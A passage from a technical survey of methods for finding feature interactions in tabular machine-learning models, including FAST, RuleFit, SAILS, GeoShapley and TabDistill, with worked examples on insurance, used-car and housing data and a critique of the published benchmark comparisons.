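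The difference can decide whether an analyst notices the pair. If the noise has a standard deviation of 4, its variance is 16, and the score of 196 is about 12 times that variance. The largest of 1,225 pure-noise scores would be about as high, even with fixed cuts. The score of 1,444 is about 90 times the noise variance and would stand out.

But finer bins also make it more likely that noise alone produces a high score, because they allow more placements of the two cuts. Eight bins allow 49 placements, 20 bins allow 361, and 64 bins allow 3,969. With 64 bins, a corner cell holds fewer than two of the 6,400 rows on average, so a quadrant can contain a single row. If that row's noise is three standard deviations from zero, it adds nine times the noise variance to the score. About 17 of the 6,400 rows have noise at least that large, and with many pairs of features, some pairs will have one of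 those rows alone in a corner.

This helps explain why average precision fell slightly when Lou and colleagues used more than 8 bins in their tests. They fitted the GA2M's functions with 256 bins, so a pair that interacts only in a small cell can still be modelled well if it is selected. An analyst who suspects local effects can rank the pairs with both coarse and fine bins, then use held-out rows to check any pair that ranks much higher with fine bins.

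### New cars of brand B12

In the French insurance data, the strongest pair, vehicle age and brand, has a local interaction that remained detectable after averaging. Its strength of 0.151 on the log of the claim rate corresponds to a typical change of about 16%. But in the cell for new cars of brand B12, which accounts for 64% of the pair's energy, Gao and Sun found a remainder of +0.85, or a factor of 2.3.

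The cell's weight on the grid is therefore about 2%, since 0.02 × 0.85² is about 64% of 0.151². The cell's remainder is 5.6 times the pair's overall strength, so the score alone is a poor guide to how much an insurer would undercharge these drivers.

Two further checks support the interaction. The model trained on separate policies gives the same cell a remainder of +0.70, which corresponds to doubling the claim rate. In the raw data, new B12 cars have more than twice the claim rate of older B12 cars or of new cars of any other brand.

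Concentration in one group is not evidence that an interaction is real. The interaction between vehicle age and region has 62% of its energy in new cars, but the second model reproduced almost none of that pattern. By contrast, the interaction between driver age and bonus-malus level, the French scale that rewards claim-free driving, is spread across the table. Compared with an additive model, a level of 95 raises the claim rate more for drivers under 36 and less for drivers over 43. At level 60 the trend reverses.

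### Splitting the data into regions

The partial dependence curve for a feature is the average of one curve per row, each showing how that row's prediction changes as the feature varies. If the feature interacts with others, these curves have different shapes, and their average may resemble none of them. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) shows this for predicted bicycle rentals by hour of the day. The curves for working days differ from those for other days, and the average curve hides the difference.

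*REPID* (2022) finds such groups with a decision tree. It tests splits on the other features, keeps the one that brings the curves within each group closest to the group's average, and repeats the search in each group. This produces a set of regions, each with its own partial dependence curve.

REPID handles one feature at a time, so two features of interest usually get different regions. GADGET, by Herbinger and colleagues, instead searches for one set of regions that reduces the interactions of several chosen features together. It also works with SHAP values and accumulated local effects. Accumulated local effects measure how predictions change across short intervals of a feature, using only the rows whose values lie in each interval, which avoids most of the unrealistic combinations of feature values that partial dependence requires. Herbinger and colleagues also provide PINT, a permutation-based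 test for interactions.

Once the search finds a region, that region's curve shows the effect at full size. In the corner example, a split at the top 5% of x₂ would produce a group whose curve for x₁ jumps by 10. But the search still favours large groups. If similarity is measured by squared distance between centred curves, this split reduces the average distance by 0.226, which equals the interaction energy. The tree would choose the 0.5 checkerboard first and might stop before reaching the corner.

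Choosing one split at a time also makes the balanced product x₁x₂x₃ hard to handle, as it is for greedy trees. The curves for x₁ slope up in half the rows and down in the other half, and splitting on x₂ or x₃ alone leaves the same mixture in both groups.

### Interactions that change gradually

Splitting the data into regions works better for an interaction with a category, such as working day or weekend, than for one that changes gradually. Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *SAILS* with a model of power consumption. REPID separates weekdays from weekends well, but when they add a term that makes the effect of the hour change continuously with temperature, a few regions are no longer enough to describe the curves.

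SAILS fits smooth curves instead:

1. Choose one feature and divide its range into intervals.
2. For each row in an interval, predict with the feature set to each end of the interval, and divide the difference by the interval's width. This gives a slope.
3. In each interval, fit an additive model that predicts the slopes from the other features.
4. Test whether each fitted curve differs from zero, and combine the p-values across intervals.

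For F(x) = x₁³ + x₂ + 0.5x₁x₂, the slope in x₁ is 3x₁² + 0.5x₂. Within a narrow interval of x₁, the first term barely changes, so almost all the variation in the slope comes from the interaction with x₂.

Working by interval helps with effects that cover a small part of the chosen feature's range. SAILS combines the intervals' p-values with a harmonic mean, which depends mostly on the smallest values. If one of ten intervals has a p-value of 0.0001 and the others have 0.5, the combined value is 0.001, well below the usual 0.05 threshold. The other features can still dilute the effect, because each additive model is fitted to all rows in its interval and its smooth curves round off sharp steps.

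Heiß and colleagues tested SAILS on simulated functions of nine features with 1,000 rows, using the true function as the model. SAILS detected the interacting features with few false positives, even when a feature irrelevant to the outcome had a correlation of about 0.85 with the chosen feature. Interactions among three or more features slightly raised the number of false positives and distorted the plots, because SAILS assumes that every interaction is between two features.

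Heiß and colleagues also applied the method to an XGBoost model of electricity use in Tetouan, Morocco, with solar radiation as the chosen feature. Low radiation during the day went with higher consumption, which they attribute to lighting under overcast skies. High radiation raised consumption when temperatures were also high, which suggests cooling. The method flagged all six other features as interacting with solar radiation, with combined p-values from 10⁻¹⁰ down to 10⁻²⁵⁰. Heiß and colleagues treat these values as a heuristic, because the slopes come from a fixed model and contain no random noise. Analysts still have to judge from the plots which interactions are large enough to matter.

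### Explaining a single prediction

Another way to avoid dilution is to explain one row at a time. *FINCH* (Kleinau, Preim and Meuschke, 2025) does this without creating artificial rows. It plots the average prediction against one feature, then repeats the plot using only rows that resemble the chosen row on a second feature, then also on a third, and so on. For a bicycle-rental prediction on a winter weekend, the user sees average predicted rentals by hour for all days, then for weekends, then for winter weekends.

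Each subset includes the 5% most similar rows, with a minimum of 50, and all rows that are nearly identical to the chosen one. These minimums make the averages steadier but can hide a very small group. For a Beacon Hill neighbourhood in the Boston data, the subset would have at least 50 rows, of which at most five satisfy the rare rule, so the $10,100 effect would shrink to about $1,000 on average. FINCH displays how the subset's values are distributed, which can alert the user to such a group.

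Because FINCH uses real rows, its curves also follow correlations in the data. In the Titanic example, Kleinau and colleagues point out that first-class passengers were probably privileged in other ways that improved their chances of survival. Two subsets can therefore have differently shaped curves even if the model is additive, because other features vary between them. FINCH's curves suggest interactions in the data, which an auditor should confirm by changing the model's inputs.

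Five machine-learning experts tested the tool and gave it 82 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire. All five struggled with the view that separates main effects from interactions, and only three eventually felt they understood it.

Oh's case-based feature importance scores a pair of features for a single prediction by comparing the model's predictions for four rows: the original row, the row with one feature replaced by its value in a background row, the row with the other feature replaced, and the row with both replaced. The score is the original prediction minus the two single-replacement predictions plus the double-replacement prediction, averaged over many background rows. In the corner example, each of the 16 affected rows scores about 9, without dilution. Averaging the absolute scores over all 6,400 rows brings the dilution back, giving 0.09. Sorting rows by their highest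 pair scores is a better way to find small groups.

Oh compared this method with k-SII, a Shapley index that averages similar differences over many combinations of the other features, and with TreeSHAP-IQ, which computes exact values for tree models. The tests used simulated functions of eight features. The table shows precision among the top k pairs, where k is the number of true pairs.

| Model | Case-based, per row | k-SII, per row | TreeSHAP-IQ, per row | H-statistic, whole dataset |
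|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| XGBoost | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.54 |
| Neural network | 0.86 | 0.95 | – | 0.15 |

When Oh averaged the per-row scores over rows, all three methods ranked every true pair above every false one. The H-statistic did so only for the random forest. The case-based method gave false pairs scores of up to 5% of the standard deviation of the predictions, compared with about 3% for k-SII. On XGBoost, the case-based method took 0.22 seconds per row, k-SII took 0.20, and TreeSHAP-IQ took 0.01.

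The benchmark gives little evidence about rare effects. Its only localised interaction occurs when x₅ exceeds 0.5, which is true for half the data, and each run explains only 20 rows. A random sample of 20 rows would include one of the 16 corner rows about 5% of the time.

Oh mainly adds labels for how a feature acts in a given prediction. For instance, a feature is "amplified" when the other features strengthen its effect, "gated" when they switch it off, and "redundant" when they already supply it. The labels were correct in 86% to 88% of simulated cases, compared with about 50% for labels based only on the signs and sizes of Shapley scores. Oh's rules worked equally well when applied to k-SII values (88% to 91%), so the gain comes from the rules rather than the case-based scores.

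In a model of medical insurance charges, the per-row scores showed that smoking has a large effect by itself and that its interaction effect changes sign at a body mass index of 30.

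## Interactions with geographic location

Most datasets record a place as two features, latitude and longitude, so an effect of place is usually an interaction between them. Suppose sellers in one city charge 10 more than sellers elsewhere. The city spans a tenth of the latitude range and a tenth of the longitude range, and the rows are spread evenly over the map. An additive model can only sum a function of latitude and a function of longitude. Its best fit predicts a premium of 1.9 in the city and 0.9 everywhere else that shares the city's latitude or longitude, so the predicted premiums form a faint cross on the map.

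A GA2M can represent a premium within a city with a pairwise term for latitude and longitude. If the premium applies to only one product, the interaction involves latitude, longitude and product, so it has order three and a GA2M cannot represent it. A GA2M can still represent a feature's interaction with location if the feature's effect changes steadily across the map. For example, if the feature's slope rises by 2 for each degree north and by 1 for each degree east, the interaction splits into two pairs, the feature with latitude and the feature with longitude.

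### Diagonal borders

FAST and ordinary trees cut the map only along lines of latitude and longitude. A single cut can find a north-south border, which is a main effect of longitude, but the same border turned by 45° is an interaction between latitude and longitude.

If rows are spread evenly over a square map and the target is +1 on one side of the diagonal and −1 on the other, an additive model explains two thirds of the variance, because the mean target rises steadily along each axis. The interaction accounts for the remaining third. FAST's best cuts capture only 9% of that third, less than the 11% they captured on the 4-by-4 checkerboard. Cuts through the middle of the map capture none of it.

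Finer cuts reduce the error slowly. On an 8-by-8 grid, the border runs through eight of the 64 cells. A model that assigns each cell to one side gets half of each of those eight cells wrong, which is 6% of the map. On a 16-by-16 grid, the error is 3%.

Li and Peng (2025) show in *Can Moran Eigenvectors Improve Machine Learning of Spatial Data?* that a single tree eight levels deep, with up to 256 end nodes, can make enough cuts to approximate a simulated spatial surface quite well. RuleFit's trees have four end nodes on average, so RuleFit has to add up many rules to approximate the same surface.

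### Used Fiat 500s

Jia and colleagues compared TabDistill, FAST and RuleFit on 1,538 listings of used Fiat 500s. The task is to predict the price from seven features, including the car's model, engine power, age and mileage, and the seller's latitude and longitude. For each method, they trained an EBM with its top ten interactions on two thirds of the listings and tested it on the rest. TabDistill finds important sets of features by masking features in a pretrained model, and these sets can contain more than two features.

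| | TabDistill | FAST | RuleFit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | model, age | model, age | age, mileage |
| 2 | model, age, mileage | model, latitude | age, mileage, longitude |
| 3 | age, mileage | model, longitude | mileage, longitude |
| 4 | age, latitude | engine power, latitude | age, latitude |
| 5 | model, age, latitude, longitude | age, mileage | age, mileage, latitude |
| 6 | model, age, latitude | age, latitude | model, age, mileage |
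| 7 | model, mileage | age, longitude | model, age, mileage |
| 8 | model, age, longitude | mileage, latitude | model, age, mileage |
| 9 | model, latitude | mileage, longitude | model, age, mileage |
| 10 | model, latitude, longitude | latitude, longitude | model, age, mileage |

Jia and colleagues highlight the three-way interaction between model, latitude and longitude, which is last on TabDistill's list. FAST ranks only pairs, so it cannot list this interaction, but it did list all three pairs within it. TabDistill's fifth entry has four features, although the stated maximum was three.

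Jia and colleagues write that RuleFit fails to capture interactions involving the seller's location. Their list partly contradicts this, because four of RuleFit's ten entries combine latitude or longitude with age or mileage. However, none of its entries includes both coordinates or combines location with model. Its last five entries are the same set of three features, probably because five different rules use them. RuleFit therefore supplied six distinct interactions, while the other methods supplied ten.

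The prediction errors are close:

| Interactions from | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabDistill | 536.1 | 509,888 | 0.8595 |
| FAST | 540.0 | 540,500 | 0.8511 |
| RuleFit | 545.9 | 523,756 | 0.8557 |

RuleFit has a larger mean absolute error than FAST but a smaller mean squared error and a higher R². Its reported root-mean-square error of 733.2 is probably a misprint, since the square root of its mean squared error (523,756) is 723.7 and the R² is consistent with that mean squared error.

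These results come from one split with about 513 test cars. The standard error of each mean absolute error, calculated from the two error measures, is about 21, twice the gap between the best and worst methods. The uncertainty of the differences is smaller because the three models make correlated errors on the same cars, but a single split is not enough to rank the methods.

As evidence for the three-way interaction, Jia and colleagues divide the map into four cells at the median latitude and longitude and give the median price of sport and non-sport cars in each. The first three number columns and the last column below are in thousands of dollars. The last column shows the price gap that a model with all three pairwise interactions but no three-way interaction would fit if the eight groups were equally large.

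| Cell | Sport | Non-sport | Gap | Gap fitted with pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South-west | 5.90 | 9.40 | 3.50 | 3.35 |
| South-east | 5.80 | 9.30 | 3.50 | 3.65 |
| North-west | 5.70 | 9.39 | 3.69 | 3.84 |
| North-east | 5.50 | 9.80 | 4.30 | 4.15 |

From west to east, the gap grows by 0.61 in the north and stays the same in the south. The difference between these changes, 0.61, is the three-way contrast, which would be zero if pairwise interactions were enough to describe the model.

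The contrast is small, though. Without the triple, the model would be off by about $76 per car, while its mean absolute error is more than $500. Removing an error of that size would lower the mean squared error by about 5,800, a fifth of TabDistill's advantage over FAST. A finer map might show a larger effect.

The medians also don't account for other features. Sport cars cost $3,500 to $4,300 less than the others, which suggests they differ in other ways, such as age. If the sport cars in the north-east are older than those elsewhere, the contrast could appear without any interaction between model and location. The triple is plausible, but the case study doesn't establish it.

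### Region codes

An analyst can replace the two coordinates with a single feature, a region code. The effect of place is then a main effect, and an effect of place that varies with a characteristic of the driver is a pairwise interaction. The French motor insurance data use such codes, and Gao and Sun tested the pairs that include region on five random splits of the data. A pair passes if a second model, trained on separate policies, reproduces enough of the pair's pattern.

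| Region paired with | Average rank of 36 | Pattern reproduced, average | Pattern reproduced, range | Splits in which the pair passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver age | 4.4 | 50% | 31% to 67% | 5 |
| Vehicle age | 4.6 | 10% | 3% to 21% | 0 |
| Bonus-malus level | 5.4 | 20% | 0% to 44% | 1 |
| Vehicle brand | 11.8 | 23% | 12% to 33% | 0 |

The first two pairs are almost equally strong in the first model, at 10.8% and 10.5% of the spread of its predictions. Driver age and region passed every time and vehicle age and region never did, a difference that a ranking by strength would not show.

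Thin data can produce this result, because each model learned its regional corrections for new cars from few policies. Suppose a region has 500 new cars, each insured for a year, with an expected 0.15 claims per car. The expected total is 75 claims, but the actual count typically differs from that by about 9, or 12%, through chance alone. A flexible model can learn this deviation as a correction, and a second model trained on 500 other cars would learn a different one. Interaction energy sums the squares of the corrections, so those with opposite signs add up instead of cancelling.

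Driver age may do better because drivers close in age behave similarly, so a model can pool many of them within a region. New cars are a single group, which the model cannot widen without including older cars.

The problem gets worse with less data. When Gao and Sun gave each model only 20,000 policies, the interaction between bonus-malus level and region was among the four strongest in every split, but the second model never reproduced more than 23% of it. An earlier actuarial study had recommended adding this interaction to the tariff.

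Larger regions would give each cell more policies but would also average over real differences within each region. Region codes are also difficult for FAST because they have no natural order. If high and low regions alternate in the sorted list, FAST can miss a real regional pattern because it cuts the list at only one point when scoring a pair.

### GeoShapley

Another remedy keeps the coordinates but treats them as one feature when explaining the model. Li (2023), in *GeoShapley*, adapts Shapley values in this way. The method switches latitude and longitude on and off together, as a single feature called GEO, and divides each prediction into four parts:

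prediction = base value + GEO + Σⱼ (feature j) + Σⱼ (GEO × feature j).

The interaction of location with feature j comes from the difference

f(S with GEO and j) − f(S with GEO) − f(S with j) + f(S),

where S is a set of other features that keep their values, and features outside the set take values from background rows. GeoShapley combines these differences over all sets S and averages over the background rows.

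For the Fiat medians, assuming equally large groups and no other features, the difference for a sport car in the north-east is 5.50 − 7.65 − 5.73 + 7.60 = −0.28. The car costs about $280 less than the separate effects of its place and model would give. This difference combines the two-way interactions of model with latitude and with longitude and the three-way interaction of all three features. Someone who only wants to know whether the effect of the model depends on the place doesn't need to separate them, and can test for a two-way interaction between place and model instead of a three-way one.

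Li first applied GeoShapley to a known function on a 50-by-50 grid, and it recovered every effect exactly. Li then trained seven models on noisy data from the same function. GeoShapley describes only what a model has learned, so its explanations were nearly perfect for a neural network that accounted for 97.1% of the variance in test data and noisy for a random forest that accounted for 90.6%.

In this simulation, both location-dependent slopes increase linearly towards a corner of the map. Each feature's interaction with location therefore splits into pairwise interactions with the two coordinates, so the simulation doesn't test three-way interactions. Li and Peng provide a harder test, with slopes that follow random smooth surfaces over a grid and over 3,109 US counties. Given only the coordinates and two other features, XGBoost and two other models recovered these surfaces well, but the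 random forest again did worse.

Li also applied the method to 16,581 house sales around Seattle, using an XGBoost model with eight features besides the coordinates. Location alone changed the predicted price by −43% to +123%, more than any other feature. Location interacted most strongly with the age of the house. Age raised prices in a few sought-after neighbourhoods, such as Queen Anne and Capitol Hill, but for most houses the interaction was not significant when Li refitted the model on resampled data.

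GeoShapley has two weaknesses for finding interactions. Its formula has no term for an interaction between two non-location features, or between two such features and location, so any such effect in the model has to go into the other terms. GeoShapley also creates unrealistic rows, even though each pair of coordinates comes from a real place. For example, the Seattle data include an indicator for waterfront houses, and replacing the location of a waterfront house can put it far from the water.

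An analyst can also treat location as one feature when computing interaction energy, by using the coordinates of 100 real rows as its values and crossing them with 12 values of another feature. Using real coordinates avoids the points in the sea that crossing 12 latitudes with 12 longitudes can produce. With 3,000 background rows, this method requires 3.6 million predictions for each feature paired with location.

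### Rotated coordinates

For trees, the simplest remedy for diagonal borders is to add coordinates along tilted axes. Møller, Beucher and colleagues (2020), in *Oblique geographic coordinates as covariates for digital soil mapping*, calculate the position of each point along an axis at angle θ, which is

x cos θ + y sin θ.

At 45° this is proportional to x + y, so a single cut on it reproduces the diagonal border from the earlier example, and the interaction becomes a main effect.

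One study mapped organic matter in a Danish field from 285 soil samples using random forests. With only two coordinates, the map had right-angled artifacts. Using coordinates along three axes at different angles gave hexagonal patterns and four gave octagonal ones, and the artifacts faded as the number of axes grew. Accuracy peaked at seven axes when the model had no other features. With 19 other features, such as elevation and vegetation indices, the error was lowest with 80 axes.

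Tilted coordinates were among the most accurate methods on four datasets, although on the three soil datasets this was true only when they were combined with other features. The differences between methods were generally small. On 155 samples from a Dutch flood plain, a model using only tilted coordinates still produced abrupt angular shapes.

Adding tilted coordinates improves maps but makes feature rankings harder to read. In the Danish field, the most important of the 80 coordinate columns ranked 12th among all features. None had more than 3.1% of the top feature's importance, but together they had 134% of it. A ranking of pairs would similarly spread an interaction between location and another feature over 80 entries. Because the columns are strongly correlated, many of these entries would be proxies for one another. An analyst who adds the columns should therefore group them before measuring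 interactions, as GeoShapley does.

Other transformations have a weaker record. Moran eigenvectors are map patterns, from broad to fine, calculated from the distances between places or from which places are neighbours. They turn an interaction between location and another feature into a sum of pairwise interactions, which FAST could rank. But in Li and Peng's tests, every machine-learning model predicted better with plain coordinates. On the grid, XGBoost explained 93.5% of the variance with coordinates and at most 91.4% with eigenvectors. Li and Peng expect eigenvectors to remain useful where neighbouring places tend to differ, a pattern that coordinates capture poorly.

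*Do Location Encoders Capture Spatial Effects?* (Kiv, 2026) tested eleven location encoders, which convert coordinates into a longer list of numbers (eight in this study). Neural networks were trained on simulated data in which slopes vary with location, and GeoShapley was then used to recover those slopes from the networks. On a small grid and on US counties, adding an encoder to the plain coordinates raised the correlation between recovered and true slopes by at most 0.02. On a global map, the best three encoders reached correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 for the slope that was harder to recover, compared with 0.93 for plain coordinates. Plain coordinates place longitudes −180° and 180° far apart, although they are the same line.

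When Kiv removed the plain coordinates, the scores of the same three encoders fell to between 0.56 and 0.64 on the small grid, so it is safer to keep the coordinates in the model. All the simulated effects were smooth, so the results may not hold for sharp borders.

### An explicit term for latitude and longitude

An analyst can also add the pair of latitude and longitude to a GA2M without relying on a ranking to select it. In the Fiat data, FAST ranked this pair tenth of 21, so keeping only the top nine would have left it out. Lou and colleagues fitted a GA2M to California house prices that predicted better than the additive model, but it contained every pair, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from location.

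Modeling a location effect that differs by product requires a term with three features, which an EBM accepts. The Fiat test doesn't show how much the interaction between model, latitude and longitude contributed, because the three lists differ in many other entries.

Modeling three features together also leaves little data in each cell. In the Fiat data, separate 8-by-8 maps for sport and non-sport cars have 128 cells in total, so the training set of about 1,025 cars averages eight per cell. Sellers cluster in cities, so many cells would have fewer or none. A coarser map would make the estimates steadier, but it would average over differences between nearby towns.

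## How FAST and RuleFit compare when their interactions feed the same model

Jia and colleagues also compared TabDistill, FAST and RuleFit on 35 regression and 44 classification datasets, each with fewer than 2,000 rows and fewer than 10 features. They gave the top one to eight interactions from each method's ranking to an EBM, which learned the shape of each term from the labels. The EBM received only the names of the features in each interaction, not FAST's quadrants or RuleFit's thresholds and coefficients, so any difference in accuracy comes from which features each method grouped together.

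They then ranked nine methods on each dataset, with 1 as the best. The methods were FAST, RuleFit and seven versions of TabDistill that differ only in the interaction index. For mean absolute error (MAE), the average ranks were 3.52 for TabDistill, 4.64 for FAST and 5.16 for RuleFit. For the F1 score on classification datasets, they were 3.05 for TabDistill, 3.81 for FAST and 4.31 for RuleFit.

### From one interaction to eight

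| Interactions in the EBM | MAE: TabDistill | MAE: FAST | MAE: RuleFit | F1: TabDistill | F1: FAST | F1: RuleFit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.82 | 3.56 | 6.71 | 2.77 | 3.66 | 4.43 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 4.68 | 5.94 | 3.07 | 4.14 | 4.70 |
| 3 | 3.26 | 4.79 | 5.47 | 2.91 | 4.39 | 4.61 |
| 4 | 3.62 | 4.18 | 5.21 | 3.20 | 3.89 | 4.73 |
| 5 | 3.27 | 5.00 | 5.41 | 3.05 | 3.98 | 4.27 |
| 6 | 3.27 | 4.68 | 5.15 | 2.86 | 3.68 | 4.18 |
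| 7 | 4.03 | 5.06 | 4.71 | 2.82 | 3.66 | 4.11 |
| 8 | 4.23 | 4.91 | 4.71 | 3.00 | 3.66 | 3.89 |

The columns average to slightly different values from the overall ranks (3.31, 4.61 and 5.41 for MAE), but the order is the same.

RuleFit does worst when the EBM gets only one interaction, probably because ranking by support can rank a rule first if it covers most rows, even if it has little effect.

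On MAE, FAST's lead over RuleFit shrinks from 3.15 places to about half a place at six interactions, and RuleFit is ahead by 0.35 places at seven and 0.20 at eight. On mean squared error, the two tie at eight, while on F1 and accuracy FAST stays ahead throughout.

The gap shrinks partly because datasets with few features offer few pairs to choose from. Five features form only ten pairs, so any list of eight pairs contains most of them. RuleFit can also supply three-feature interactions, which FAST cannot, but Jia and colleagues did not test whether these explain RuleFit's lead at seven and eight interactions.

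TabDistill's lead also has exceptions, since FAST ranked ahead of it on area under the ROC curve at five interactions (4.00 against 4.11) and six (3.66 against 4.00).

### What average ranks hide

Apart from the Fiat case, the published tables contain only ranks, which show the order of the methods but not the size of the differences between them. A method that loses by a tenth of a percent drops as many places as one that loses by a third. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a better list of interactions would noticeably improve predictions.

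The seven versions of TabDistill also distort the ranks. Without ties, the ranks of nine methods would average 5, but with one interaction the nine MAE ranks average only 2.5. Ties must therefore be common, with tied methods sharing the best place. The seven versions have ranks between 1.56 and 1.91, which suggests that they often chose the same interaction.

The average ranks with one interaction, 1.82 for TabDistill and 3.56 for FAST, don't show that TabDistill's first choice beat FAST's on most datasets. Suppose that the seven versions of TabDistill always tie, that FAST beats them on half of the datasets and loses to them on the other half, and that RuleFit always comes last. FAST ranks first and TabDistill second when FAST wins, and TabDistill ranks first and FAST eighth when FAST loses. The two are evenly matched, but their average ranks are 1.5 for TabDistill and 4.5 for FAST, which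 are further apart than the actual ranks.

The difference in rank between FAST and RuleFit also depends on where the seven versions rank. If FAST beats RuleFit on a dataset, it ranks eight places higher when all seven versions fall between them and one place higher when none do.

Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, warn about this situation, in which researchers enter a new method together with its variants. In one of their examples, two methods each win on 10 of 20 datasets by the same margin. After three other methods are added, the two have mean ranks of 2 and 3.5, and the standard test finds the difference significant. Benavoli and colleagues recommend tests that use only the two methods being compared, such as the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the sizes and signs of the paired differences.

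The choice of index matters about as much as the choice of method. When TabDistill ranked interactions by their Fourier terms, its average MAE rank was 4.61, almost the same as FAST's 4.64, even though it used the same TabPFN model and queries as the best version. Jia and colleagues made the Faith-Banzhaf index their default because it ranked well on these same datasets, so its average rank of 3.52 is somewhat optimistic.

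### Stability

On the regression datasets from the TabArena collection, Jia and colleagues also measured how much each method's list of interactions changes with sample size. They selected eight interactions with each method on samples of 100 to 400 and computed the share that also appeared in the same method's list at a sample size of 500.

| Sample size | TabDistill | FAST | RuleFit |
|---|---|---|---|
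| 100 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| 200 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 300 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| 400 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

The sample size may not mean the same thing in each column. For FAST and RuleFit, it must be the number of rows, since neither method queries a model. For TabDistill, the paper describes it as the query budget of SPEX. If so, TabPFN was given the same labelled rows at every sample size, and TabDistill's list was less likely to change.

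Some overlap is expected by chance. Seven features form 21 pairs, so two random lists of eight pairs would share 38% of their entries on average. If the lists can also contain triples, there are 56 candidates and the expected overlap falls to 14%. RuleFit's overlap of 0.51 could therefore be further above chance than FAST's 0.60.

FAST's overlap barely changes between 100 and 400 rows. This may be because the pairs near the bottom of its list have nearly equal scores, so small changes in the data swap them. Overlap measures consistency, not correctness, so a method that made the same mistakes at every sample size would score 1.

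### What the benchmark mixes together

FAST and RuleFit searched the data for interactions, while TabDistill searched TabPFN's predictions. TabPFN predicts small datasets well. On the regression datasets from the PMLB collection, it had an average MAE rank of 1.63 among six models, compared with 2.26 for an EBM with four TabDistill interactions and 3.30 for XGBoost. TabDistill's advantage could therefore come from SPEX, from TabPFN, or from both. Running FAST and RuleFit on TabPFN's predictions, which is ordinary distillation, could separate the two effects, but Jia and colleagues don't report such a test.

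On 42 classification datasets, TabDistill was still the best or close to it when it used TabICL, another pretrained model for tables, instead of TabPFN. This makes it less likely that the result depends on one particular pretrained model, but FAST and RuleFit again had only the data, with no pretrained model.

In another experiment with 10,000 simulated rows and 15 features, Jia and colleagues trained a decision tree, replaced the labels with its predictions, and compared how well TabPFN and an EBM with FAST's pairs could reproduce them. TabPFN did better at tree depths from one to ten. The experiment did not test whether either method identified the interacting features, and it left out RuleFit, whose rules have the same form as the tree's.

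Rich Caruana co-wrote both the benchmark and the 2013 paper that introduced FAST, and Chandan Singh, another co-author of the benchmark, helped write imodels, the package that supplied RuleFit. These ties don't explain why both methods lost to TabDistill, the new method in which the researchers had an interest. A more concrete concern is that FAST produced its usual ranking, while RuleFit ran with default settings and a ranking that Friedman and Popescu did not propose.

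### Accuracy as evidence of an interaction

A more accurate EBM shows that a list of interactions is useful for prediction, which is what Jia and colleagues set out to measure, but it doesn't show that the interactions are real. When Gao and Sun used held-out loss to choose among FAST's pairs, 85% of the chosen pairs were false.

A model limited to single features and pairs can be more accurate than a more flexible one even when the true function contains three-feature interactions. Hu and colleagues simulated a function with two such interactions, using 500,000 rows. With uncorrelated features, XGBoost, which can represent three-feature interactions, had a mean squared error of 0.337, compared with 0.559 for GAMI-Lin-T, which fits only single features and pairs. When the correlation between the features was 0.5, XGBoost's error was 0.386 and GAMI-Lin-T's was 0.337. Someone judging by accuracy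 in the correlated case would wrongly conclude that the function has no three-feature interactions. Hu and colleagues explain that correlation lets single-feature and pair terms absorb part of the three-feature effects.

A model can also predict poorly even when its list of interactions is correct. In the simulation with 45 true pairs and correlated features, FAST found all 45, but the EBM still predicted poorly. The same could happen in the TabDistill benchmark, since it evaluates every method's list with an EBM.

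### Other direct comparisons

Krishnamoorthy's comparison covers 40 classification datasets and is more direct in one respect, because it includes paired tests. It compares two complete models, an EBM with five pairs chosen by FAST and RuleFit with its own rules and weights. Neither was Krishnamoorthy's own method. The EBM's area under the ROC curve was higher on 25 datasets, RuleFit's on 14, and they tied on one. The average difference was 0.007, with a p-value of 0.033 after correction for 15 comparisons.

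Nearly all of the difference on the 24 real datasets comes from the small ones. The EBM beat RuleFit on all eight datasets with 1,000 rows or fewer, by 0.021 on average. The largest gaps were on hepatitis, with 155 patients (0.843 against 0.798), and heart disease, with 303 (0.895 against 0.855). On the other 16, which have more than 3,000 rows each, the average difference was 0.001, and RuleFit did better on four. This fits RuleFit's poor results in the TabDistill benchmark, where every dataset is small.

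Some of the 16 simulated datasets contain interactions of a known kind:

| Simulated interaction | Features | EBM with FAST's pairs | RuleFit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or | 10 | 0.949 | 0.949 |
| Three products without main effects | 12 | 0.969 | 0.955 |
| Two pairs among many irrelevant features | 100 | 0.956 | 0.878 |
| A pair obscured by correlated features | 15 | 0.904 | 0.900 |
| Parity in two groups of three features | 12 | 0.507 | 0.508 |

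RuleFit matched the EBM on the exclusive-or data, although neither feature in an exclusive-or has a main effect for a greedy tree to find. With ten features, a tree is much more likely to split on a relevant one by chance than with 100, where RuleFit fell far behind. Both methods did no better than chance on the parity data, where the outcome depends on groups of three features and no single feature or pair is informative. RuleFit can represent three-way interactions, but its trees didn't find these.

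The simulated datasets have 10,000 rows each, so the table gives little evidence of how the methods would do on small datasets. It also reports only predictive performance, and RuleFit could reach 0.900 on the correlated data with rules that use the wrong features.

*META-ANOVA* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2024) lists results for how well RuleFit and other methods identify interacting pairs in ten simulated functions with known interactions. The score is the area under the ROC curve for ranking true pairs above false ones, where 0.5 is chance. RuleFit averaged 0.764, with scores ranging from 0.584 to 0.946 across the functions. Additive Groves (called Grove in the FAST experiments) averaged 0.870, Meta-ANOVA 0.922 and Neural Interaction Detection 0.951.

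Choi and colleagues copied all these figures except their own from earlier work and did not include FAST. The functions come from the test suite of Tsang and colleagues, who score an interaction among three or more features by the pairs it contains, so RuleFit gets no credit for identifying a whole triple.

The first of the ten functions is also the one Lou and colleagues used to test FAST, so the two methods can be compared indirectly. FAST ranked one false pair above one of the eleven true pairs, which gives an area of 0.997. RuleFit's area on this function was 0.754. The results come from separate experiments, but the gap is large.

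### A fairer test

A fairer comparison would apply every method to the same trained model. It could proceed as follows:

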